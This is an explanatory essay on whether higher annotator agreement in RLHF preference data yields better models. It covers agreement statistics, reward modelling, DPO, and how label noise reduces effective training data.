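# Does higher annotator agreement in RLHF preference data produce better models?

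## Preference data and how annotator agreement is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. It follows pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. A pre-trained model can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to answer questions well. In RLHF, annotators read two responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response they prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger.

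Two people who read the same pair of responses often prefer different ones. Teams that build preference data have tended to treat this disagreement as a defect to reduce, assuming that labels people agree on make a better model. For example, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained all their annotators to match the researchers' own judgements and dismissed the lowest performers. Whether the assumption holds depends on how training uses the labels and what the agreement figure measures.

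### From a choice to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label saying which response the annotator preferred. For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowd workers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest one and continued the conversation from there. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two. Workers also marked how strong each preference was. The researchers discarded comparisons marked with the weakest preference strength and weighted the rest equally. Ouyang and colleagues instead asked annotators to rank four to nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

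Most of this detail is dropped before training. Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that almost everyone reduces the data to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. This can hide large differences in agreement. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reprints two pairs of summaries from the dataset of Stiennon and colleagues, each with 22 votes. The votes split 11 to 11 on summaries of a post about a road trip, but all 22 went to the same summary of a post about dating a married man. Most pairs in that dataset have only one label, which can't show whether other annotators would agree.

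The next step is to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Engineers usually make one from a language model by replacing its output layer with a layer that yields a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

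$$\Pr(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,A) - r(x,B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two responses, r is the score and Δ is the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

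$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

averaged over the dataset, with y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that such data can settle only differences in score: add the same constant to every score and the loss does not move.

If all 22 votes on the road-trip summaries entered the training set, the loss on that pair would be lowest at a gap of zero, which accurately reflects the tied vote. If only one vote entered, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened in favour of the summary that annotator chose, just as it does for the unanimous pair.

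With a reward model in hand, engineers train the policy, meaning the language model that will actually answer prompts. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. The objective has a second term:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

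The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference model, usually the same language model after training on human-written example answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without that penalty, the policy may start producing responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, for which a high score no longer means that people would like the answer.

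Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution of the problem above. The best policy for a reward r is the reference model reweighted by the reward:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

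Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and nobody can compute it in practice. But the equation also runs backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x), and since the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

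DPO removes the separate reward-modelling stage but still relies on preference labels and the Bradley-Terry assumption. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy ranks contrary to their labels. A mislabelled pair therefore gets the most weight when the policy has already learned the correct order from the rest of the data.

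Human labels are now used alongside other signals. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes two alternatives. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model supplies the preference labels because human annotation is hard to scale. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a mathematical answer or runs the code. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most model providers still depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it. In Lambert's useful division of the field, preferences are for questions with no right answer, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. One would also expect people to differ on these questions.

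### Agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. With more than two annotators per item, researchers commonly average over all pairs. Raw agreement includes agreement by chance, so two annotators who choose between two responses by tossing coins will still agree half the time.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two annotators, subtracts the free part:

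$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement between two annotators, and p_e is the agreement they would reach by chance if each kept the same overall frequency of labels but assigned them to items at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative below that. If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs and each picks response A half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.46.

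Now suppose that response A always comes from a newer model and B from an older one, and that each annotator prefers the newer model in 80% of cases. Chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The same 73% now gives (0.73 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.16. With 200 pairs the counts could look like this:

| Labels | Both chose A | Both chose B | Chose differently | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
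|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 73 | 73 | 54 | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Skewed | 133 | 13 | 54 | 73% | 68% | 0.16 |

The annotators disagree on 54 pairs in both rows. A kappa for pairwise choices means little unless the reader knows what the labels stood for. If the researchers shuffled the order of the responses and recorded each choice as "left" or "right" instead of "newer" or "older", the skewed labels would become roughly even and kappa would return to about 0.46, even though no judgement had changed.

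Many interfaces ask for more than a bare choice. On a five-point scale running from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", plain kappa treats every mismatch alike, so that "much better" against "slightly better" counts as badly as a flat contradiction. Weighted kappa grades the mismatches:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

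O_ij is the share of items that one annotator put in category i and the other in category j, E_ij is the share expected by chance, and k is the number of categories. The weights shown are quadratic. On the five-point scale, a disagreement between neighbouring answers has a weight of 1/16, one between a slight preference for A and a slight preference for B has a weight of 1/4, and one between opposite extremes has a weight of 1.

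Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the average distance between labels on the same item, and D_e is the average distance between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. Alpha can be computed for any number of annotators, even if some skipped items. The analyst chooses the distance measure, which can be a same-or-different measure, a squared difference, or something more elaborate. For the balanced example above, alpha is also 0.46.

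That choice of distance changes the measured agreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why annotators disagree. To test their categories, three of them coded the causes of disagreement in 50 examples from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 preference pairs. An example could have several causes. Kappa, which counted only identical sets of causes as a match, was 0.59. Alpha, which used a distance that gives partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 on the same codings.

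None of these statistics measures how disagreement is spread over the pairs. If 84% of people would prefer one response and 16% the other on every pair in a dataset, two random annotators agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). Agreement is also 73% in a second dataset where everybody agrees on 46% of the pairs and splits evenly on the rest. With balanced labels, kappa is 0.46 for both. Every label in the first dataset carries some information about the more popular response, but more than half the labels in the second are coin tosses. Discarding disputed pairs would remove the coin tosses from the second dataset, but in the first it would remove pairs no different in kind from those kept. Distinguishing the two cases requires several labels per pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison and checked agreement on a shared pool that made up about 10–20% of each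 annotator's questions.

### Published levels, and why they do not form a ranking

The annotators whose labels trained InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues call "quite high". In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) cite the same figure alongside one of about 63% from Anthropic, and conclude from the two that agreement is low and that the data therefore contains incorrect and ambiguous labels.

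OpenAI's figure measures how often annotators agreed with one another, while Anthropic's measures how often crowd workers agreed with the company's researchers. OpenAI's annotators had taken a screening test and received detailed instructions. Anthropic's team selected workers for the quality of their writing, did not filter them by agreement, and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. Any of these differences could explain the ten-point gap, as could the difference between judging open-ended chat and judging requests from OpenAI's customers. Screening is an uncertain explanation because a second group of OpenAI annotators, who had not taken the test and whose labels were not used in training, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

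The difficulty of the pairs matters at least as much. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization work, annotators agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons. Agreement between annotators and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of hard pairs and 80% of easy ones, and on about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons. The figures for agreement between annotators and researchers exclude every case in which either side was indifferent, which removes some of the closest calls.

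In the same project, where enough annotators had labelled the same comparison, the researchers took the most common label among three. This raised the match with the researchers' own choice from 72% to 77%. The 77% figure measures how well a small panel predicts the researchers' choices, and does not directly measure how often annotators agree with each other. If each annotator had an independent 72% chance of matching the researchers on every comparison, a majority of three would match about 81% of the time. The shortfall suggests that mismatches cluster on certain comparisons, where extra votes help less.

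Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked to judge. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports 61.65% agreement when crowd workers gave one overall preference, against 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged each separately. In *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, human agreement averages 67.0% but ranges from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven task categories. That average is a leave-one-out rate, which compares each annotator with the others who judged the same item, so it measures something different from agreement between two individuals.

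MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are ordinal datasets. MultiPref's four annotators per pair could declare a tie or say whether a preference was slight or significant, and Zhang and colleagues report a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.268. For HelpSteer2, whose annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, they report 0.389, including the high-disagreement samples that the released dataset omits. We can't safely conclude that MultiPref's annotators agreed far less than OpenAI's, even though OpenAI's 72.6% agreement converts to a kappa of about 0.45 if labels are balanced. OpenAI's figure covers only which response annotators chose, while MultiPref's also covers ties and degrees of preference, and the prompts and responses differ.

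Papers also report margins of error differently. Ouyang and colleagues give 95% intervals, while Stiennon and colleagues give one standard error, which is about half as wide for the same data. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of the major RLHF papers that found no agreement statistics in most of their methodology sections. An agreement figure is most useful within a single project, where the pairs, the question and the formula stay fixed and only one thing changes.

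### Three claims in one assumption

"Higher agreement gives better models" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others:

- Models trained on high-agreement data are more consistent. They give equivalent answers or scores when someone rewords a prompt, repeats it or changes it in ways that should not matter.
- They do better on new prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data.
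- They get higher ratings from independent evaluators, meaning people, models or tests that had no part in labelling or filtering the training data.

A model can do well on one test and poorly on another. A reward model that scored responses by length alone would give nearly the same scores if a prompt were reworded, but it would consistently underrate short, good answers. A policy might please the annotators who trained it, even on new prompts, but disappoint anyone who does not share their taste for, say, bulleted lists. Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training annotators did. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but the experiment did not vary agreement, so it does not show whether labels with more agreement would have made InstructGPT better.

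An experiment that varies annotator agreement has to specify how. Agreement rises when annotators make fewer mistakes, but also when the pairs are easier to judge, when someone discards the pairs they disagree on, or when the annotators have picked up the same habits. There is no reason to expect these changes to have the same effect on a model.

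## What produces high or low agreement

Suppose that a share p of annotators would choose response A in a given pair and the rest would choose B. Two annotators drawn at random agree if both choose A, which happens with probability p², or if both choose B, with probability (1 − p)². So:

$$\text{expected agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 1 - 2p(1-p)$$

Agreement on a pair of responses is 50% when annotators split evenly and 100% when they all make the same choice. It falls when annotators label carelessly, want different things, or compare responses of similar quality. It rises when they share a habit, such as preferring long answers, whether or not the labels are right. A single figure for a whole dataset combines all of these effects.

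### Careless annotators and close pairs

Under the Bradley-Terry model, equally careful annotators agree more often when the gap between two responses' scores is larger. With a gap of 0.5, each annotator prefers the higher-scoring response with probability 0.62, and two annotators agree 53% of the time. With a gap of 2, these figures rise to 0.88 and 79%.

Now let each annotator press the wrong button on a random 10% of pairs. The amount by which agreement exceeds 50% shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2 × 0.1)², or 0.64:

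| Score gap | Share choosing the better response | Agreement, careful annotators | Agreement, 10% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | 52% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 57% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 69% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 76% |

Careless annotators who judge pairs with a gap of 3 agree more often than careful ones who judge pairs with a gap of 1. A team could therefore raise its agreement figure by pairing strong responses with weak ones, even if its annotators did no better work. In Stiennon et al., researchers also agreed more often on easy pairs than on hard ones.

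### Two datasets with the same 73%

Suppose the two datasets from section 1, which both have 73% agreement, differ in what causes the disagreement. In the first, the slip dataset, every annotator would recognise the better response on careful reading, but each label has an independent 16% chance of error. In the second, the coin-toss dataset, annotators make no such errors, but on 54% of the pairs they find the two responses equally good and pick at random.

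An agreement filter does different things to the two:

| Filter | Slip dataset | Coin-toss dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels must match | Keeps 73% of pairs; 3.5% of those have the wrong label | Keeps 73% of pairs; 37% of those are coin tosses |
| Five labels must match | Keeps 42% of pairs; almost none have the wrong label | Keeps 49% of pairs; 7% of those are coin tosses |

With two labels per pair, keeping only the pairs where the labels agree raises the share of correct labels in the slip dataset from 84% to 96.5%. But the discarded pairs are ones where one annotator made a mistake, and a third label with a majority vote would give the right answer on 93% of all pairs without losing any prompts. Discarding makes more sense for coin-toss pairs, where extra votes don't help because neither response is better. However, the two-label filter removes only about half of these pairs, because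 two random labels agree half the time.

Three labels per pair are not enough to tell the slip dataset from the coin-toss dataset. The chance that three annotators are unanimous is 1 − 3p(1 − p), which depends on p(1 − p) just as pairwise agreement does, and is about 60% in both datasets. A fourth label distinguishes them, because votes split two against two on 11% of the pairs in the slip dataset and on 20% in the coin-toss dataset. MultiPref has four annotators per pair, the minimum needed to see this difference.

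Discarding pairs reduces the share of possible comparisons that the data covers, which is a drawback even when the remaining labels are perfect. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, built a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, and an ideal annotator who always preferred the response that matched the prompt. Both the reward model trained on these labels and the policy trained against it ended up far from the best solution. The researchers attribute this to disturbances in training and to the small share of possible comparisons that the data covered.

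### Asking the same person twice

Even four labels per pair can't show why a vote was tied. Perhaps everyone was indifferent, or perhaps half the annotators firmly wanted one response and half the other. Repeating the question to the same people would settle it. If annotator i chooses A with probability pᵢ on each occasion, and doesn't remember the earlier answer, then for any pair

$$\text{self-agreement} - \text{agreement between annotators} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

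where the variance is taken across annotators. If everyone is indifferent, both kinds of agreement are 50% and the difference is zero. With two firm and equal camps, self-agreement is 100% while agreement between annotators stays at 50%.

Few preference datasets allow this subtraction. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note that widely used RLHF datasets rarely have the same person rate the same output twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their choices after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, so the margin of error is at least 11 points either way. Still, the figure is close to the agreement other projects report between different people, which suggests that much ordinary disagreement may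 come from people who would not reliably repeat their own choices.

The unstable labels were on pairs marked "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on pairs marked "much better". When two responses are close in quality, people thus agree less with their own earlier judgments as well as with each other.

Annotators are more consistent on some judgements than on others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reversed order. Of 24 repeat ratings for each kind of similarity, between 16 and 19 matched the original exactly and none differed by more than one point. Similarity may be better defined than preference. However, accepting one-point differences is also a more lenient standard, because on a preference scale one point can turn a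 slight preference into a tie.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. A language model turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers counted two prompts as similar if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more.

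| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent | Rate for the median annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (20%) | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (36%) | 37% |

These rates measure inconsistency only if similar prompts call for the same score. Often they don't, because annotators are asked to score the responses, which can differ even when the prompts are identical. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses.

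A robustness check strengthens this concern. In a much wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, the inconsistency rate was 55%, and it stayed between 54% and 55% as the required similarity rose from 0.6 to 1.0. If loose matching of prompts were producing the differences, stricter matching should have reduced them. More likely, most of the differences come from the responses, which were not matched.

In the 44 clearest cases, an annotator gave inconsistent scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes (answers from people who have no real opinion) and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, such as when one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. These classifications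 depend on the researchers' interpretation of each case. The researchers selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases don't measure how often people are consistent. A preference pair records only which response did better, so a person whose scores drift by 30 points between sessions might still put two responses in the same order.

The PluriHarms result comes from seven pairs of prompts, only three of which the researchers judged to be equivalent. In each of the other four, they thought one prompt was more harmful, for example because it asked how to win the trust of children under 12 while its counterpart asked about teenagers. A careful annotator should score the two prompts in such a pair differently. On the three equivalent pairs, 71% of the repeat scores fell within 15 points of each other and 17% differed by more than 30.

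Equivalence is debatable even there. Two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average scores of 80 and 65. The annotators as a group evidently saw a difference between "ignoring alarms" and "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms", perhaps with reason. On a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives' education, only 5% of scores differed by more than 30 points.

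Ghafouri and colleagues also tested the effect of dropping inconsistent annotators. They used another measure, which compares the variance of a person's scores within a harm theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with the variance in random sets of that person's scores. Annotators below the median on this measure gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than those above it. The researchers then repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, or 18.6%.

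The effect is large, but the filter may have selected for strictness rather than quality. Prompts within a theme vary in severity, so an annotator who distinguishes mild from severe privacy violations will show more variance than one who condemns them all. Using only the less consistent half of the annotators also changed the verdict on 11 prompts, so part of the effect comes from replacing one group of people with another. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered labels, and they call the effect on reward models an open question.

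### When people want different things

Some disagreement would remain with any amount of care. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each would easily give the same labels when shown the same examples again. Zhang and colleagues' categories for disagreement in MultiPref include several such differences, which reflect diverging preferences rather than label errors.

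A forced choice hides cases in which people would be satisfied with either response. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, instead asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. On 85 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two of the responses. The researchers illustrate how this can happen with the date of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 for someone thinking of the Federation of Malaya and 1963 for someone thinking of the formation of Malaysia. An annotator who would accept either answer but must choose one will produce a label that looks like a judgement of quality.

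The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it appears because the participants' high acceptance rate is enough to explain it. They accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If every rating were an independent draw at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have two or more majority-accepted responses, and around 20 prompts would have several responses accepted by all three people. Chua and colleagues found 23 such prompts.

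The participants' written reasons are more persuasive. On a question about using Malay in a private company, a majority accepted both a reply with practical workplace advice and a reply about language and national identity, because each dealt with something they thought mattered. Participants could accept both replies and still prefer one, but the study did not ask which they preferred, so it can't show how many of these prompts would have produced disagreement in an ordinary preference dataset.

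### Habits that annotators share

Agreement can be high because annotators give nearly every item the same label. For *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs. Their kappa was 0 because kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which was also 99.5%.

Kappa does not expose a shared rule such as "choose the longer response". If the interface shuffles the order of the responses, two annotators who only compare lengths will each choose the left one about half the time, and they will have 100% agreement and a kappa of 1.

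A partial habit is more realistic. Take the slip dataset again, and suppose that on 30% of pairs both annotators choose the longer response, which is the better one only half the time. On the rest they behave as before:

| | No shared habit | Both follow length on 30% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 73% | 81% |
| Kappa | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Correct labels | 84% | 74% |
| Correct labels after a two-label filter | 96.5% | 79% |

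Agreement rises by eight points, but the share of correct labels falls by ten. The filter also stops working well because it keeps every pair where the habit determined the label.

The 30% is an illustration, and real length effects may be smaller. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a consistent but modest tendency for the chosen response to be longer, too weak for length alone to separate chosen from rejected responses. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which examined answers to clinical cases, winning responses were systematically longer, and preference was negatively associated with scores on safety-critical criteria. Preferring longer answers is not always a mistake. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, reports that longer, more confident or emoji-filled answers may win even when the information is no better, but that this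 effect is difficult to separate from what users genuinely prefer.

Well before RLHF, computational linguists worked out why patterned errors are worse for training than random ones. Many then treated a kappa of 0.8 as proof that labels were fit for use and 0.67 as tolerable. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, tested that rule in a simulation with known true labels. They generated 3,000 items with five possible labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human coders, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of them. They scored the network on the remaining 1,000 against both the corrupted labels and the true ones. Across 200 versions of the data, kappa ranged from 0 to 1.

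Random errors by the simulated coders had little effect on the network, even at very low kappa, because the errors contained no pattern to learn. The network's true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy because some of its correct answers were counted as mistakes when the labels were wrong.

The result reversed when the coders overused one label. The network learned the overuse along with the real relationship, and because the test labels had the same fault, repeating the coders' errors counted as correct. Below a certain kappa, the network's measured accuracy was therefore higher than its true accuracy. That kappa was around 0.55 when the item's features strongly predicted the label. For weaker relationships it was in the range that researchers considered tolerable, and for the weakest it could be above 0.8, so no single threshold was safe. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*,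 Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) similarly concluded from a study of word meanings that standard agreement measures are neither necessary nor sufficient for a high-quality dataset.

The simulation used classification with five labels, but the same mechanism applies to preference pairs. A reward model that has learned to give longer responses higher scores will do well on held-out pairs if the annotators who labelled those pairs also favour longer responses.

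Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns in annotators' disagreements. If two annotators' errors are random, their labels on the items they disagree about should be unrelated. This test doesn't work when annotators choose between only A and B, because one annotator's label on a disputed pair always determines the other's. Researchers would instead have to check whether length, tone or formatting predicts which annotator chose which response. If all the annotators share a habit completely, it produces no disputed pairs, so finding it requires a comparison with people outside the group. Yan and colleagues consulted domain experts, whose judgements their human annotators matched only about 70% of the time.

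## How wrong labels affect training

The assumption that higher agreement improves models is most plausible when every disagreement is a random mistake, unrelated to what the responses contain, as in the slip dataset from section 2. In that case, higher agreement means only that fewer labels are wrong. Even then, it is often better to spend money on more pairs than on cleaner labels.

### How flips weaken the signal

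Let e be the chance that a label is wrong, the same for every pair. Take a set of pairs that look alike to the model, for example pairs in which A names a source and B does not, and suppose that A is the better response in a share p of them. Annotators will record A as the winner in most of those cases, and by mistake in a few of the others. The recorded share is

$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

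Flipping labels at an error rate of e multiplies the gap between A's true share and 50% by 1 − 2e. If A is better 90% of the time, annotators with a 16% error rate will choose it 77% of the time, and annotators with a 40% error rate will choose it 58% of the time. A remains the more common choice as long as e is below one half.

The model has to estimate this share from a limited number of pairs. When the share is near one half, random scatter in the estimate is about 1/(2√n) for n pairs, whether or not some labels are wrong. So the flips shrink the quantity to be detected but leave the scatter as it was. Scatter falls only with the square root of n, which means that making up for a signal 1 − 2e times as large takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs. Put the other way round:

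$$n_{\text{effective}} = n\,(1-2e)^2$$

| Wrong labels | 0% | 10% | 16% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pairs that 100 pairs are worth | 100 | 64 | 46 | 36 | 16 | 4 | 1 |

Raising the label error rate from 0% to 10% reduces the effective amount of data by about a third, while raising it from 30% to 40% reduces what remains by three quarters.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for a trained policy. They bound the difference in expected reward between the best possible policy and the one that training produces:

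$$\text{reward shortfall} \;\le\; \frac{C}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Here d is the number of policy parameters, and C collects the terms that do not depend on n or e. To keep the shortfall the same as at e = 0, n must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², which means about 2.2 times as many pairs at e = 0.16.

The proof assumes that labels flip at random at a single, known rate and that careful preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. It also assumes that the policy is log-linear, meaning that the log-probability of a response is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of fixed features, as when only the last layer of a language model is trained. The responses in the dataset must vary along every feature. If the features change during training, the bound contains an extra term that does not vanish as n grows. The bound is an upper bound for a corrected version of DPO, so it shows that 2.2 times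 as many pairs are enough for that version, but not that ordinary DPO needs that many.

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that ordinary DPO learns the recorded share p̃ instead of the true share p, even with unlimited pairs. The policy still ranks the responses correctly, but it treats a 90% preference as a 77% one and moves less far from the reference model. Lowering β would partly offset this.

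### Spending 3,000 labels

Suppose a team can pay for 3,000 labels, each with an independent 16% chance of error. It could label 3,000 pairs once each or 1,000 pairs three times each. With three labels per pair, it could take the majority vote or use an agreement filter to keep only the unanimous pairs.

| Use of the labels | Pairs for training | Wrong labels | Worth in clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
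| One label per pair | 3,000 | 16% | 1,387 |
| Majority of three | 1,000 | 6.9% | 744 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 597 | 0.7% | 581 |

The cleanest dataset contains the least information. Most of the difference comes from labelling fewer pairs, but the filter also discards useful data. On each of the 403 disputed pairs, two of the three votes cancel out, and the remaining vote has the usual 16% chance of being wrong, so a disputed pair is as informative as a pair with a single label. Together, the 403 pairs contain about as much information as 186 clean pairs. A team that kept them at a reduced weight would have the equivalent of 767 clean pairs in total. Soft labels, discussed later, are one way to keep such pairs.

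The ranking changes if pairs are expensive. The example includes only the cost of labels, but writing a prompt and producing two responses also costs money. If that costs more than about 2.3 times as much as a label, as it may when specialists write the prompts, the majority vote gives more information for the money than single labels. It also gives more information if the team has only 1,000 prompts. The unanimous filter remains worse than the majority vote in both cases because it uses the same labels but discards some of them.

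Keeping only unanimous pairs can work better than using single labels or majority votes if the right labels are very easy to predict. The effective-size formula is accurate where p is near one half, but overstates the value of noisy labels elsewhere. Where A is better 95% of the time, the model learns how strong the preference is from the 5% of exceptions, which are hard to distinguish from labeling errors when the error rate is 16%. For such pairs, without the approximation, single labels are worth about 421 clean pairs, majority votes about 356 and unanimous pairs about 520. Unanimous pairs become more valuable than single labels once a perfect model could predict the right label about 93% of the time.

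Errors that aren't independent can make single labels look better or worse. If a misleading response fools all three annotators, extra votes don't correct the label, and single labels look even better. But suppose one of the three annotators always picks the longer response, which is the better one half the time, while the other two make the usual 16% of errors. Collecting more single labels will not average this out, because a third of them follow a rule the model can learn. Majority voting lowers the share of wrong labels from 27% to 16%. The unanimous filter lowers it to 3.5%, but it keeps only pairs where the longer response wins, because the third annotator never votes for a shorter one, so a model could fit that dataset perfectly by always preferring the longer response.

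Extra pairs also differ in how useful they are. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on growing samples of four public preference datasets. Larger samples improved accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, they often made no difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. Effective sample size measures how much a model can learn from a dataset about similar pairs, so labelling three times as many pairs helps little if they are unlike the ones the reward model will have to judge.

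### Experiments that flip labels on purpose

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on existing preference data and treated its scores as the truth, which gave them a correct label for every pair of responses. They generated eight responses to each prompt with a much smaller language model, T5-Large (770 million parameters), and used the reward model to label pairs of them. They then corrupted a chosen share of the labels and trained the small model on them with DPO. They used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's responses beat those of the model it started from. They did five to ten runs per setting on TL;DR, the Reddit summarization task that Stiennon and colleagues used, and on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues.

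With fewer than 30% of labels wrong, each extra 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, an extra 10 points could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The effective-size formula predicts this pattern, because the same increase in error removes a much larger fraction of the remaining information when the error rate is already high. With 45% of labels wrong, a hundred pairs carry about as much information as one clean pair, yet policies still beat their starting model more than half the time. With 50% wrong, the labels contained no information and training made the model worse.

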